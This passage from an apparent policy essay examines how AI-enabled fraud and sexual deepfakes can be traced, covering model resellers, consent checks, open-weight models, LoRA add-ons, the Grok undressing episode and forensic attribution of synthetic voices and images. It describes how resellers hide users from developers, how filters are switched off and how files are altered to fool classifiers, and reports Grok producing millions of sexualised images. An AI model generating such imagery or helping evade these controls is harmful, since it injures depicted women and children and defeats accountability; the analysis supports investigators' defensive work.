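The seller would also be a poor source of compensation, because it can earn far less from a tool than victims lose to the frauds the tool enables. All of Haotian AI's known revenue, for example, would cover less than 4% of the money that Fideuram sent abroad, though nothing connects Haotian AI to that fraud.

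### Companies that resell access to hosted models

Di Girolamo's investigation shows how a reseller can make a hosted model's accounts and logs much less useful for tracing. C4ADS interviewed scammers in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines, then examined company registers, website registrations and the software the scammers used. It focused on two sellers, 007TG and KT, whose tools handled translation, chat and staff monitoring. The tools did not clone voices, but a voice-cloning service could be resold in the same way.

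KT's main product lets a user write to people on 14 social media platforms in more than 100 languages. It translates messages using services such as ChatGPT, Google Translate and DeepL. It also includes a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and remembers what the user has told it about a profession. A scammer with no knowledge of finance could use the chatbot to pose as an investment adviser for weeks.

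007TG sold a similar tool, SCRM Champion, which drafts automatic replies with OpenAI's models and can pass a victim from one scammer to another. A second 007TG product, CloudSeven, lets managers watch their workers' screens. C4ADS found more than 20 AI models and model suppliers in CloudSeven's code, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, but could not tell which of them, if any, did the monitoring.

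Both sellers concealed who was behind them, in different ways. C4ADS found no registered company called 007TG in any of the places it searched. Di Girolamo concluded from shared website registrations that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a Singapore marketing company with respectable partners. HiSeven signed a memorandum with Alibaba Cloud in 2024, and Alibaba's online marketplace listed two of the 007TG tools. HiSeven did not mention 007TG on its website.

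KT's makers claimed it belonged to a company in Singapore, but the company does not appear in the country's business register. The file information in KT's software lists the lead developer of a free programming tool as the copyright holder. KT's makers had used the tool and apparently left its default settings unchanged, so an investigator who trusted the file information would have identified an uninvolved programmer.

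Resale can hide a scammer from a model's developer. Suppose 500 people use a chat tool built on a hosted model, and the tool's seller has one account with the developer. When a scammer asks the tool for a reply to a victim, the seller's software sends the request to the developer under the seller's account. The developer has a record of the text, the time and the business customer to charge, but it has no account for the scammer and may see the seller's internet address instead of the scammer's.

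The developer may still recognise fraud from the content of the messages. But it would have to find the fraudulent messages in the traffic of a customer whose stated business is translation or customer service, and ordinary companies also send thousands of friendly messages to strangers. SCRM Champion also used Dify, a service that can combine several requests into one and filter data before it reaches a model. Di Girolamo did not establish that 007TG used the filter, but a seller that did could leave the developer with even less to examine.

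A developer that does detect the fraud can close the seller's account. This would stop all 500 users for a while, which is more than closing a single scammer's account would do. But it would not identify any of the users, and a tool like CloudSeven, which has a long list of models, could switch to a different supplier.

To go further, an investigator needs the seller's customer list. KT accepted cryptocurrency and operated mainly through Telegram, so the list might contain little more than usernames and wallet addresses. In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had damaged its systems and that it was closing. Di Girolamo could not determine whether this explanation was true. 007TG took down its websites and Telegram channels, and HiSeven also appears to have stopped operating. The closure may have removed the most direct way to trace the model developers' logs to 007TG's customers.

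Even a complete customer list might lead to the wrong person. Many workers in scam compounds have been trafficked, and their managers punish them for missing quotas. The person who typed the messages may have been acting under threat, and the manager who chose whom to defraud and took the money may never have used the chat tool.

The C4ADS interviews show that scammers used these tools, but not how many did or how much money they stole. The sellers marketed their products to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and some customers may have been such businesses. C4ADS mostly examined the parts of the software that run on the user's computer, so it could not see how the sellers handled their accounts with OpenAI or other companies. The description of resale above is based on how such products normally work, and these sellers may have done some things differently.

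### Identity and consent checks

Di Girolamo recommends that AI developers verify customers' identities before giving them API access. KT could not have passed a check of its advertised company name against Singapore's business register, but HiSeven was a real company with real offices and would probably have passed.

A check on HiSeven would have given the developer a name to hand to the police, but it would not have identified the scammers who used the tools. To identify them, the developer would have to require HiSeven to check its own customers and keep the results. A seller that depends on customers who want to stay anonymous would lose business by checking them properly, and the developer would find it hard to tell whether the seller had done so.

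Separately from checking a customer's identity, voice-cloning services can ask for the consent of the person whose voice they are copying. At its simplest, this means the customer ticks a box to promise that the speaker agrees. The caller in the Lyon case would have ticked it, and the service would have recorded a false promise from an unknown person. A stricter service could ask the speaker to read aloud a sentence it has just chosen, then compare the voice with the uploaded sample. The caller would have found this check much harder to pass because he had only a holiday video.

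A strict consent check can therefore prevent a fraud without helping anyone to trace it. With an identity check, a verified customer can still clone a stranger's voice, but the police would know whom to look for. A service would need both checks to protect people like the mother in Lyon. A fraudster who runs an open-source model on a private computer does not have to pass either.

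## What is lost when a model can be downloaded

Every request to a hosted model passes through the operator's servers, so the operator can require identity and consent checks, keep records and cut off users. In July 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued one of its users and told the court that it suspends and terminates accounts, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). It also reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which alerts the police in the United States.

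Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does not deal with an operator at all.

| What the operator of a hosted model has | What is left after a download |
|---|---|
| Accounts, with contact details and login times | At most, a hosting site's record that someone fetched the file |
| Payment details of subscribers | Usually nothing, because the file is free |
| Logs of prompts, uploaded photos or recordings, and outputs | Whatever the user keeps on their own computer |
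| Filters that refuse some requests | Filters that the user can switch off |
| The power to suspend a user | Nothing |
| The power to change or withdraw the model for everyone | The power to change the official download, but not the copies people already have |

A developer can supply a filter with the weights, but the user can turn it off. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one large model-sharing site prohibits or restricts. Only 45 came with the standard safety filter, and the descriptions of eight of those explained how to disable it.

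A private computer may hold better evidence than an operator's logs, including the prompts, the source photos and every failed attempt, but the police have to know whose computer to seize. The output sometimes helps, since image files can carry metadata that identifies the model and software used to produce them, though not the person who used them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that users can often remove this metadata completely.

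### Fine-tuning, add-ons and merged models

People who download a model can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as photographs of one actress. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters and needs a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves those parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on.

A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose one of them, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as *W*, so the adapted model can use

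*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

Together, *A* and *B* contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the numbers in *W*. This makes the add-on quick to train and its file small and easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined how much effort it takes to adapt an image model to depict a particular person. Guidance on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, recommends using 20 to 30 pictures of the person. According to one video tutorial, the process takes 15 minutes on an expensive gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The Internet Watch Foundation gives similar figures for a model of a particular child.

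A user can also add *BA* to *W* permanently and save the result as a new full model, or blend the parameters of several models. Both are called merging. A merged model has no separate add-on file to find, and the only account of what went into it may be the one its maker chose to write.

Suppose an investigator has a sexual deepfake of a schoolteacher and somehow knows the whole history of the model used to make it. Stability AI released the base model, SDXL, under its own name. Other developers built a model called Illustrious from SDXL. A Civitai user trained a LoRA on the teacher's photos, a second user merged it into a model made for pornography, and a third copied the result to another site. A fourth person downloaded it and made the picture. Anyone can find Stability AI, but the three users who trained, merged and copied the model may have left only usernames, and the person who made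 the picture may not have left even a username.

In the records that Wang and colleagues collected, about 92% of the entries list the base model that was adapted. Makers have a practical reason to include it, because an add-on generally works only with the kind of model it was trained for. Three families, Illustrious, Pony and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, account for almost four-fifths of the listed bases. The people who adapted the base models used 7,372 different accounts.

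A username can still help identify a model's maker, especially if the maker sells things. One group of 668 models on three sites was connected almost entirely through two shared Google documents. One was an order form with prices for 649 characters and art styles, and the other displayed 914 completed commissions. Other makers sell through Ko-fi or Patreon, which have to know where to send the money.

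On Civitai, users can also post "bounties" for a model of a particular person. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), the site places a notice on some of these requests that limits them to non-commercial and "worksafe" use and explains how the person shown can ask for removal. An investigator could ask Civitai who posted the request, but the perpetrator might be that person or anyone who downloaded the model later.

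Even the makers lose track of their models. Wang and colleagues found four makers who had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases let the makers find unauthorised copies with a web search, and may cause strictly moderated sites to delete those copies. They do not help the makers find anyone running the model at home.

### Copies that outlast a ban

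Hosting sites can remove a model, but the effect depends on whether anyone has copied it elsewhere. About 41% of the models in the collection were copies or listings that one site had taken from another. Many were on CivArchive, which was founded to preserve models removed from Civitai and similar sites and publishes no content policy.

CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues followed its links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, a large general site for sharing AI models. The files were uploaded by 424 accounts, and four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face depends heavily on users to report bad content, and users are unlikely to report a file when they can't tell what it does.

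Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so people seem to have been saving copies more than leaving the site. Of the 8,318 models the researchers found on CivArchive, 997 were still available there after disappearing from Civitai.

These figures need some care because Wang and colleagues counted each version and copy separately, used a language model to classify the descriptions, and counted a model as harmful if it broke the rules of any one of seven sites. Sexual content accounts for 76% of the collection and infringement of intellectual property, such as copied cartoon characters, for 38%, with some models in both groups. Only 935 models, about 4%, were for imitating real people. Drawing a cartoon character without permission is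 much less serious than making a sexual deepfake of a colleague, but the models for both are copied in the same way, and the ban fails for the same reason.

### Models made to imitate real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied deepfakes more directly. They used Civitai's API to collect every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were LoRAs. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

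The tag is misleading, because some of the people were not celebrities. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the makers' 2,804 accounts, about half had uploaded just one model, while one had uploaded 975. Tips totaled roughly $1,500, so few people can have been doing this for the tips.

The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone downloaded. They read the names and descriptions and judged that 2,083 were meant to imitate real people. Of these, 96% imitated women. Deepfake models made up 29% of the variants of Flux, which came out in August 2024, compared with 7% of the variants of Stable Diffusion.

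It is harder to say how many of these models people used for sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and relied on what the makers wrote, which marked about 12% of the 2,083 models as also sexual. The true share may well be higher, since Civitai's rules on real people gave makers a reason not to mention sexual uses. At the time, a maker could follow those rules by keeping the sample pictures decent, whatever the model could do. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops hosted image models, during the study, but the counts come from public data that anyone could have collected.

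Download records could sometimes narrow the search for the person who made a picture. "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, and a typical one probably had fewer, because a few very popular models raise the average. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a common base model, had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If an investigator could show that a particular LoRA had been used to make a picture, and a site had kept its download records, there might be a few hundred candidates instead of millions. If the LoRA was of a little-known woman, some of those candidates might know her. This would not work against a perpetrator who trained the LoRA at home from 20 photos, because there would be no public copy to download.

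### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If both years' totals include videos, still images fell by about a third and videos account for all of the growth.

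More recent figures come from Report Remove, a service for British children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the people who made the fakes may have used ordinary editing software rather than AI.

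The foundation's analysts describe open-source models as the tools offenders prefer, because the models run offline with no moderation. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, they found 202 models, some of them trained to reproduce known victims. They also saw offenders warn one another against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, saying the company could keep data and link it to a person. Some forums ban members who try to use such tools.

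This is unusually direct evidence that logs and accounts deter some offenders. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) describes users of a dark-web forum who boasted in January 2026 of making sexual images of girls with Grok Imagine, a hosted tool. The analysts say that a good deal of this material passes through encrypted networks they cannot monitor, so we can't tell from their work what share of offenders avoids hosted tools.

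The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, also finds that misuse of open-weight models in general is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute. A 2025 update from the same project put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka estimates the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An ability that first appears in a hosted service that keeps logs may therefore be available a few months later in a model people can run at home without logs.

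### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of women and children, for instance by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), it posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and by a conservative estimate at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

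The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of them showed children. The centre's estimate is higher partly because it used a broad definition that included swimwear and counted images of men and children.

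The tool that made these pictures and the company that ran it were already known, and each request on X came from an account. At first X dealt with the problem through those accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes a statement in which the company blamed the people writing the prompts and threatened them with suspension and legal consequences.

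In mid-January, about three weeks after the requests began, X changed what all its users could do with the Grok account. In a statement quoted by The Christian Post, it said it had blocked everyone, including paying users, from using the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would still undress people. Stability AI could not make a similar change to the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

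Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also had a company to investigate, and it opened a case against X's operating company on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) still listed the case as open, nine months after it began, with no decision on whether X had broken the law.

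The accounts did lead the police to some users. In its July lawsuit, xAI said that during 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which had led to at least 244 arrests (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, CNN). The ratio of about one arrest for every 300 reports isn't a success rate, because one person can be the subject of several reports and some investigations will still be under way. xAI also had an interest in looking vigilant, since it was facing legal trouble of its own.

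Prosecutors in Pennsylvania alleged in April 2026 that a man had used Grok to make child abuse images. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1562*, xAI had sent seven reports flagging an account over 37 files, and investigators said they found that account on the man's phone. If he had used a downloaded model, there would have been no operator to send the reports.

Logs help only if the operator acts on them. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action in which the plaintiffs say that a man made 7,000 sexual images from one photo of his stepdaughter, taken when she was 11, and that xAI's system reported him only after an especially violent prompt. They also accuse X and xAI of obstructing police investigations. If these allegations are true, thousands of requests passed through the company's servers before it reported any of them.

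### How much open release adds to the harm

Critics of open release see the operator as the last point of control. Once the weights are released, nobody can take them back, and anyone can train the safeguards away. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects a simple choice between open and closed. It accepts that released models cannot be contained, but credits them with enabling research, widening access to powerful tools and driving innovation.

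Defenders of open models ask about marginal risk, the researchers' term for the harm that open release adds to what people could do anyway. People made fake nudes in Photoshop long before they had image models, and a telephone fraudster can hire a mimic. On this argument, a critic has to show that a crime committed with an open model would have been rarer or less serious without it.

Requiring every model to run on a company's servers would also have drawbacks. With a downloaded model, someone who is about to lose their voice to motor neurone disease can clone it at home, without giving the recordings to anyone. A hospital can transcribe consultations without sending them outside the building. Small firms can build on a free model instead of renting one from a competitor. The first two uses are private because nobody outside keeps a log, but the lack of a log also protects the fraudster.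 It is hard to see how a developer could monitor fraudsters without also monitoring patients and hospitals.

The evidence doesn't show that open models are driving AI fraud, or that they make no difference to it, because we have no count of how many frauds used open models and how many used hosted ones. Haotian AI, the live face-swapping software, is probably based on free tools, while the chat software that C4ADS found in scam compounds relied on OpenAI's hosted models. Nobody has publicly identified the tool behind the Fideuram call.

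The Lyon caller used a subscription website and never downloaded anything, but the website's owners had built it on a laboratory's open-weight model. Without that model, they might have had to rent one from a company with stricter rules, or might not have started the business. Many hosted tools are built this way. Wang and colleagues found that just two companies that run models for other people offered 3,930 of the models in their study. So when defenders point out that a hosted tool could have done the same harm, it matters whether that tool depends on open release.

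The added risk from a downloadable model also depends on what we count as harm. If a fraudster switches from a hosted tool to a downloaded one, the victim loses the same €8,000, so a comparison of losses would show no added risk. But the police lose a user account that might have led them to the caller. How useful that account would have been depends on the operator. A careful operator might have had the caller's verified name, while a model developer dealing with a reseller like 007TG might have had only the reseller's name.

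Even when a model can be downloaded, some people find it more convenient to pay a seller. Haotian's customers pay for help with free software, and a company that runs models for other people saves them the price of a graphics card. Both kinds of seller can keep records, so in practice a download removes every point of control only for people with the skill and equipment to do without help.

The case that open models add to the harm is stronger for sexual images of a particular person. Photoshop takes skill and time for every picture, while a LoRA can produce any number of pictures once someone has trained it, and most large hosted services try to refuse such requests. Grok was an exception for those few weeks, when a user needed only one photo and a sentence of instructions, so an open model offered little that a user of X could not get more easily. Once X blocked the requests, anyone who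 still wanted to make such pictures had more reason to download a model. Similarly, if every hosted voice-cloning service adopted a strict consent check, the check would stop fraudulent callers who cannot run a model themselves, and the others would move to tools that keep no record of them.

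## Identifying the tool or the speaker from the file alone

If the Lyon caller ran a downloaded model at home, the only evidence of the tool outside his computer is the sound of the call. Suppose the mother's phone recorded it. An analyst could try to determine whether the voice is synthetic, which tool made it, and who used it. In the laboratory, software can often identify the tool. It does worse on real recordings, and it can hardly ever identify the user.

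People are poor judges of whether a voice is synthetic. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on recognising speakers, cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 people. Listeners took a clone and the real person for the same speaker in about 80% of trials, but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Software detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy when the sound has passed through a phone network or messaging app (*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, 2026). Even from a correct detection, the police learn only that the caller used some tool.

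### How a classifier recognises a generator

Identifying the tool that made a file, called generator attribution, relies on small, regular errors in the tool's output. Many speech systems first produce a rough map of how loud each frequency should be at each moment. A vocoder then turns the map into sound and has to fill in the fine detail, where it may repeatedly put slightly too much energy in one frequency band. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call such unintended traces passive fingerprints, unlike watermarks, which developers add on purpose. They had ten generators produce the same sentence and found a different pattern of excess and missing energy for each.

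Image generators leave comparable traces. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a classifier on 750 labelled images from each generator. Their program cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, and a small neural network gives each square a score for every candidate generator. If *s*(*i*, *k*) is the score of square *i* for generator *k*, the program adds up

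*S*(*k*) = Σ *w*(*i*) *s*(*i*, *k*)

over all the squares and picks the generator with the highest total. The weights *w*(*i*) prevent overlapping squares at the edges from counting twice. Training adjusts the network until the true source usually gets the highest score.

### Tests with known generators

In closed-set tests, where every generator also appeared in the training data, Livne and colleagues' program identified the right one of 25 image generators 98.9% of the time, and the right one of 27 for 95.0% of images that other researchers had collected online. For speech, *Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.76% accuracy in the same kind of test, with 110 classes of system from MLAAD, a large multilingual collection of synthetic speech.

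These scores depend on how finely the researchers divide the generators. Neamtu and colleagues had merged versions of the same system into one class. In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) found that their best classifier scored 99.65% on families of systems but only 88% on individual models. In *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell particular pairs of models apart. When two models had the same design and the same training data, the classifiers did little or no better than chance in two of three cases.

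Even correctly identifying the model might not be enough for the mother's claim against the voice-cloning website. Other sites may run the same open-weight model, so she would still need to show which site the caller used.

### Tests with new generators

An open-set test includes generators that were absent from training, and the program should label their output "unknown". Neamtu and colleagues held back 20 generators, using ten to choose a threshold and ten for the test. At a threshold that caught 95% of clips from unseen generators, their program labelled about 2% of clips from known generators as unknown.

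Negroni and colleagues got a much worse result from a test that is closer to an investigator's situation. They trained the program on systems in one version of MLAAD and tested it on 11 families added in the next version. On average, it rejected 69% of the new clips and attributed the rest to a family from its training data. It rejected only 2.4% of the clips from a system called Veena, and matched 99.7% of them most closely to a single known model, a fine-tuned version of Orpheus. The mistake is understandable because both systems build on the same language model, but an investigator who relied on that match would have written to the wrong developer.

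Fine-tuned models caused the same problem with images. Livne and colleagues' program often attributed images from an unfamiliar variant to a related model it knew, with high confidence. Thousands of people are constantly making such variants and uploading them to sharing sites as add-ons and merged models. *IncreFA* (2026) argues that image generators inherit so much from one another that keeping a fixed list of them is increasingly impractical.

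Commercial services raise a similar difficulty because outsiders may have few labelled samples from the services' latest models. *Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (2026) therefore uses a dataset in which two such services, ElevenLabs and PlayHT, appear only in the open-set test.

Researchers can update a classifier quickly once they have samples from a new generator. Livne and colleagues extended a classifier from 17 generators to 27 by retraining only its last layer, which took about two minutes. It then identified the ten new generators 85% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. But someone first has to notice that a new generator exists and collect its output.

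The effect of updating an existing model is less clear. Li and colleagues expect audible traces to change, because developers work on how a voice sounds, and inaudible ones to last longer. They tested this indirectly, using two generators to produce happy, sad and angry speech rather than comparing successive versions of a model. Accuracy barely changed for one generator, but for the other it fell by 18 points on angry speech from unfamiliar speakers.

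### Compression, phone lines and unfamiliar voices

A recording of a real fraud has usually gone through a phone network or an app that discards part of the sound. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, measured how this affects attribution by compressing clips in several formats and strengths. The table compares the worst MP3 results for one of Shi's classifiers with losses from a change of speaker or language.

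| Change from the training conditions | Study | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speakers and new sentences | Li and colleagues | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| French speech instead of English | Negroni and colleagues | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| Japanese speech instead of English | Negroni and colleagues | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Very heavy MP3 compression, speech systems | Shi | 98% | About 45% |
| Very heavy MP3 compression, audio codecs | Shi | 92% | About 21% |

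Shi's scores combine the share of each source's clips that the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. The classifier chose among only three to five sources, so 21% is no better than guessing. But the compression was far harsher than in an ordinary music file, and some milder settings did not lower the scores at all. The drop also depended on the classifier. The loss for a particular phone call would be hard to predict without testing that kind of call.

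Phone calls may be especially difficult, because for 38 of the 44 families that Negroni and colleagues studied, the most useful part of the sound was above 3,000 hertz, and a traditional phone line carries almost nothing above 3,400. Newer networks carry more, and a classifier trained on phone audio might find other clues. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on degraded audio reduced the errors that phone transmission caused.

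Classifiers may also do worse on new speakers because they rely partly on recognising familiar ones. A speech generator's test clips often use the voices of the people who recorded its training data, so a classifier can score well by recognising the speakers. Firc and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell from about 0.99 to 0.74, on a scale up to 1, when the speaker was the same across generators. The Lyon caller cloned someone whose voice was in no training set, so a classifier that relied on familiar speakers would be of little use.

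Ordinary handling interferes less with identifying the source of an image. Livne and colleagues also trained their program on compressed, blurred and resized copies, which made it much more robust and lowered its accuracy on clean images only from 98.9% to 98.0%. But they applied one alteration at a time, and a picture that people save, crop and repost may have gone through several.

A perpetrator can also alter a file on purpose. Li and colleagues found that a change most listeners did not notice made their best classifier fail on almost half the clips it had previously identified.

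### Why the tool does not identify its user

The traces come from a model's parameters and the software around them, which are the same in every copy. If 5,000 people have downloaded a voice model, even a perfect classifier would only narrow the search for the caller to those 5,000.

If the model is hosted, its operator may be able to find the request in its logs, but it would then identify the caller from the account rather than from the file. A model trained at home might leave its own traces in the file, which the police could compare with a model on a suspect's computer. Classifiers have trouble telling closely related models apart, which suggests that such a comparison would often be inconclusive.

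Speech-to-speech software may be a partial exception, because it changes the sound of the fraudster's voice but keeps much of the rhythm and manner of speaking. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, took recordings of 46 people on video calls and used each person's speech to drive clones of all 46 voices. An ordinary speaker-recognition program mostly responded to the cloned voice. After Gerstner retrained it on 40 of the people, it showed some ability to recognise which of the other six was talking.

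Six people are too few to support an error rate for police work. The method also needs samples of the suspect's speech, so the police must already have a suspect. It does not apply if the fraudster typed the words, because nobody's speech is driving the clone.

### Searching for a voice

Speaker-recognition software can also look for the person whose voice a clone resembles. In a fraud like the one in Lyon, even a perfect match would lead to the wrong person. The Lyon call would be matched to the son, and the Fideuram call to the lawyer whose voice the fraudsters had copied. But a voice actor might use such software to find unauthorised clones.

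Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested voice-matching software on recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. The software turns each recording into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are similar enough. Kato enrolled about 1,100 of the actors in a database, then cloned the voices of 65 freelancers who were not in it, so that any match would implicate an innocent person.

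A general-purpose program trained mostly on English speech matched about half of these clones to an enrolled actor. It matched the freelancers' real recordings almost as often (49%), which suggests that the matches result from a database full of similar voices and not from the cloning. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without copying anyone in particular, and the same program matched 17% of them to an enrolled actor.

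The program missed many clones too. When Kato cloned enrolled actors' voices with a tool called Seed-VC, it failed to recognise the right actor in 32% of clones, and in 19% its best match was somebody else. A stricter threshold reduced the wrong matches to 0.3%, but the program then recognised only 14% of the clones.

A program trained on Japanese voice actors did much better. It missed 18% of the Seed-VC clones and matched 1.5% to the wrong actor, but it still matched 14% to 18% of the freelancers' clones to someone in the database. It also lacked the gender bias of the general program, which had misidentified women almost four times as often as men.

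Voice actors are hard to tell apart because each performs in many styles. Kato found them harder to distinguish than members of the public. Kato recommends using speaker-identification software to select clips for human review, not to order takedowns or penalties automatically. Nobody has tested whether the reviewers would do better than the software.

### Ten innocent matches

False matches multiply with the size of the database. Suppose the Lyon caller had an accomplice who played the lawyer in his own voice, and the police compare that voice with recordings of 10,000 known fraudsters. The software wrongly matches two different people once in a thousand comparisons, which sounds very accurate. The search should still produce about

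10,000 × 0.001 = 10

innocent matches for this one clip. If the accomplice is in the database and the software has a 90% chance of finding him, the police can expect 0.9 correct matches and 10 false ones. Someone picked at random from the list of matches would be the right person about 8% of the time. If the accomplice is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to the son's cloned voice. The caller might be in the database, but the search would compare the clone with the caller's real voice, so it would probably miss him and still return about ten other people.

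Kato's results suggest that a false match rate on the order of one in a thousand is realistic. With the general program, each freelancer's clone matched an average of about five of the 1,100 enrolled actors. At that rate, a database of 10,000 people would produce 40 to 50 innocent matches per clone. The specialised program would produce about two. These are rough extrapolations from voice actors and may be too high for other people.

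### Voice matches in court

A prosecutor might tell the court that the match has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. That confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent, which is about 92% in the example.

Yang and colleagues recommend expressing the strength of voice evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect was speaking divided by its probability if someone else from the relevant population was. Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. If the court knows only that the accomplice is one of the 10,000 people in the database, the odds against any one of them start at 9,999 to 1, and a match reduces them to about 11 to 1 against. If the police had already used bank records to identify one suspect, and the court thought there was an even chance that he made the call, the same match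 would raise the odds to 900 to 1 in favour. The court therefore needs to know how the police found the suspect and how many voices they searched.

A match could also mean that someone cloned the suspect's voice. If a clone would also match 90% of the time, the ratio between "he said it" and "someone cloned his voice" is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the match doesn't help the court choose between them. This is a realistic possibility, because Kato's specialised program recognised 82% of the Seed-VC clones as the person they imitated. Yang and colleagues conclude that a close match does not by itself show that the apparent speaker spoke. That principle would have protected the lawyer in the Fideuram case if the bank had kept a recording, but it also lets someone who really made a threatening call blame a clone.

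Courts have trusted voice evidence too much before. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who had worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported 99.65% accuracy in identifying speakers by comparing printed images of their speech, which he called voiceprints. His tests used isolated words, and the speaker was always among the candidates. By the early 1970s some American courts were admitting such evidence, while others rejected it. A large study then found that, under conditions closer to casework, examiners who were required to reach a decision made false identifications in about 6% of comparisons. In 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution.

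Negroni and colleagues' program scored 99.65% at naming the family of a speech generator in a closed-set test. An expert who gave a court that figure would also have to explain how the program performs on new generators and on calls like the one in evidence. If it has never been tested on such calls, the court can learn very little about the case from the figure.

### Linking cases and narrowing an inquiry

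Defenders of attribution can reply that detectives don't need proof to follow a lead. If the same unusual tool made the voices in 20 frauds, one gang may be behind them, and a bank account from one case could help solve the others. The police may not even need to know the tool's name. Livne and colleagues' program could group images by source even when they came from generators it had never seen.

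Firc and colleagues tested whether software could tell if two speech clips came from the same generator. At a threshold where false links and missed links were equally common, the error rate was about 9% on clips from the collection they had trained on and about 31% on clips from a different one. When they allowed only one false link per thousand unrelated pairs, their standard program found 19% of the true links in the first collection and about 1% in the second.

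A police force with 1,000 recordings would have 499,500 pairs to compare. If almost all pairs are unrelated, that threshold gives about 500 false links. If 1,000 of the pairs share a generator, the program would find about 190 of them at the better rate and 12 at the worse one. Comparing a few cases that already have something else in common, such as the same script or bank, would produce far fewer false links.

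Correctly linking two files to the same tool is more useful when the tool is rare. Two frauds that used the same privately trained model probably have something else in common, but two that used a popular free model may not.

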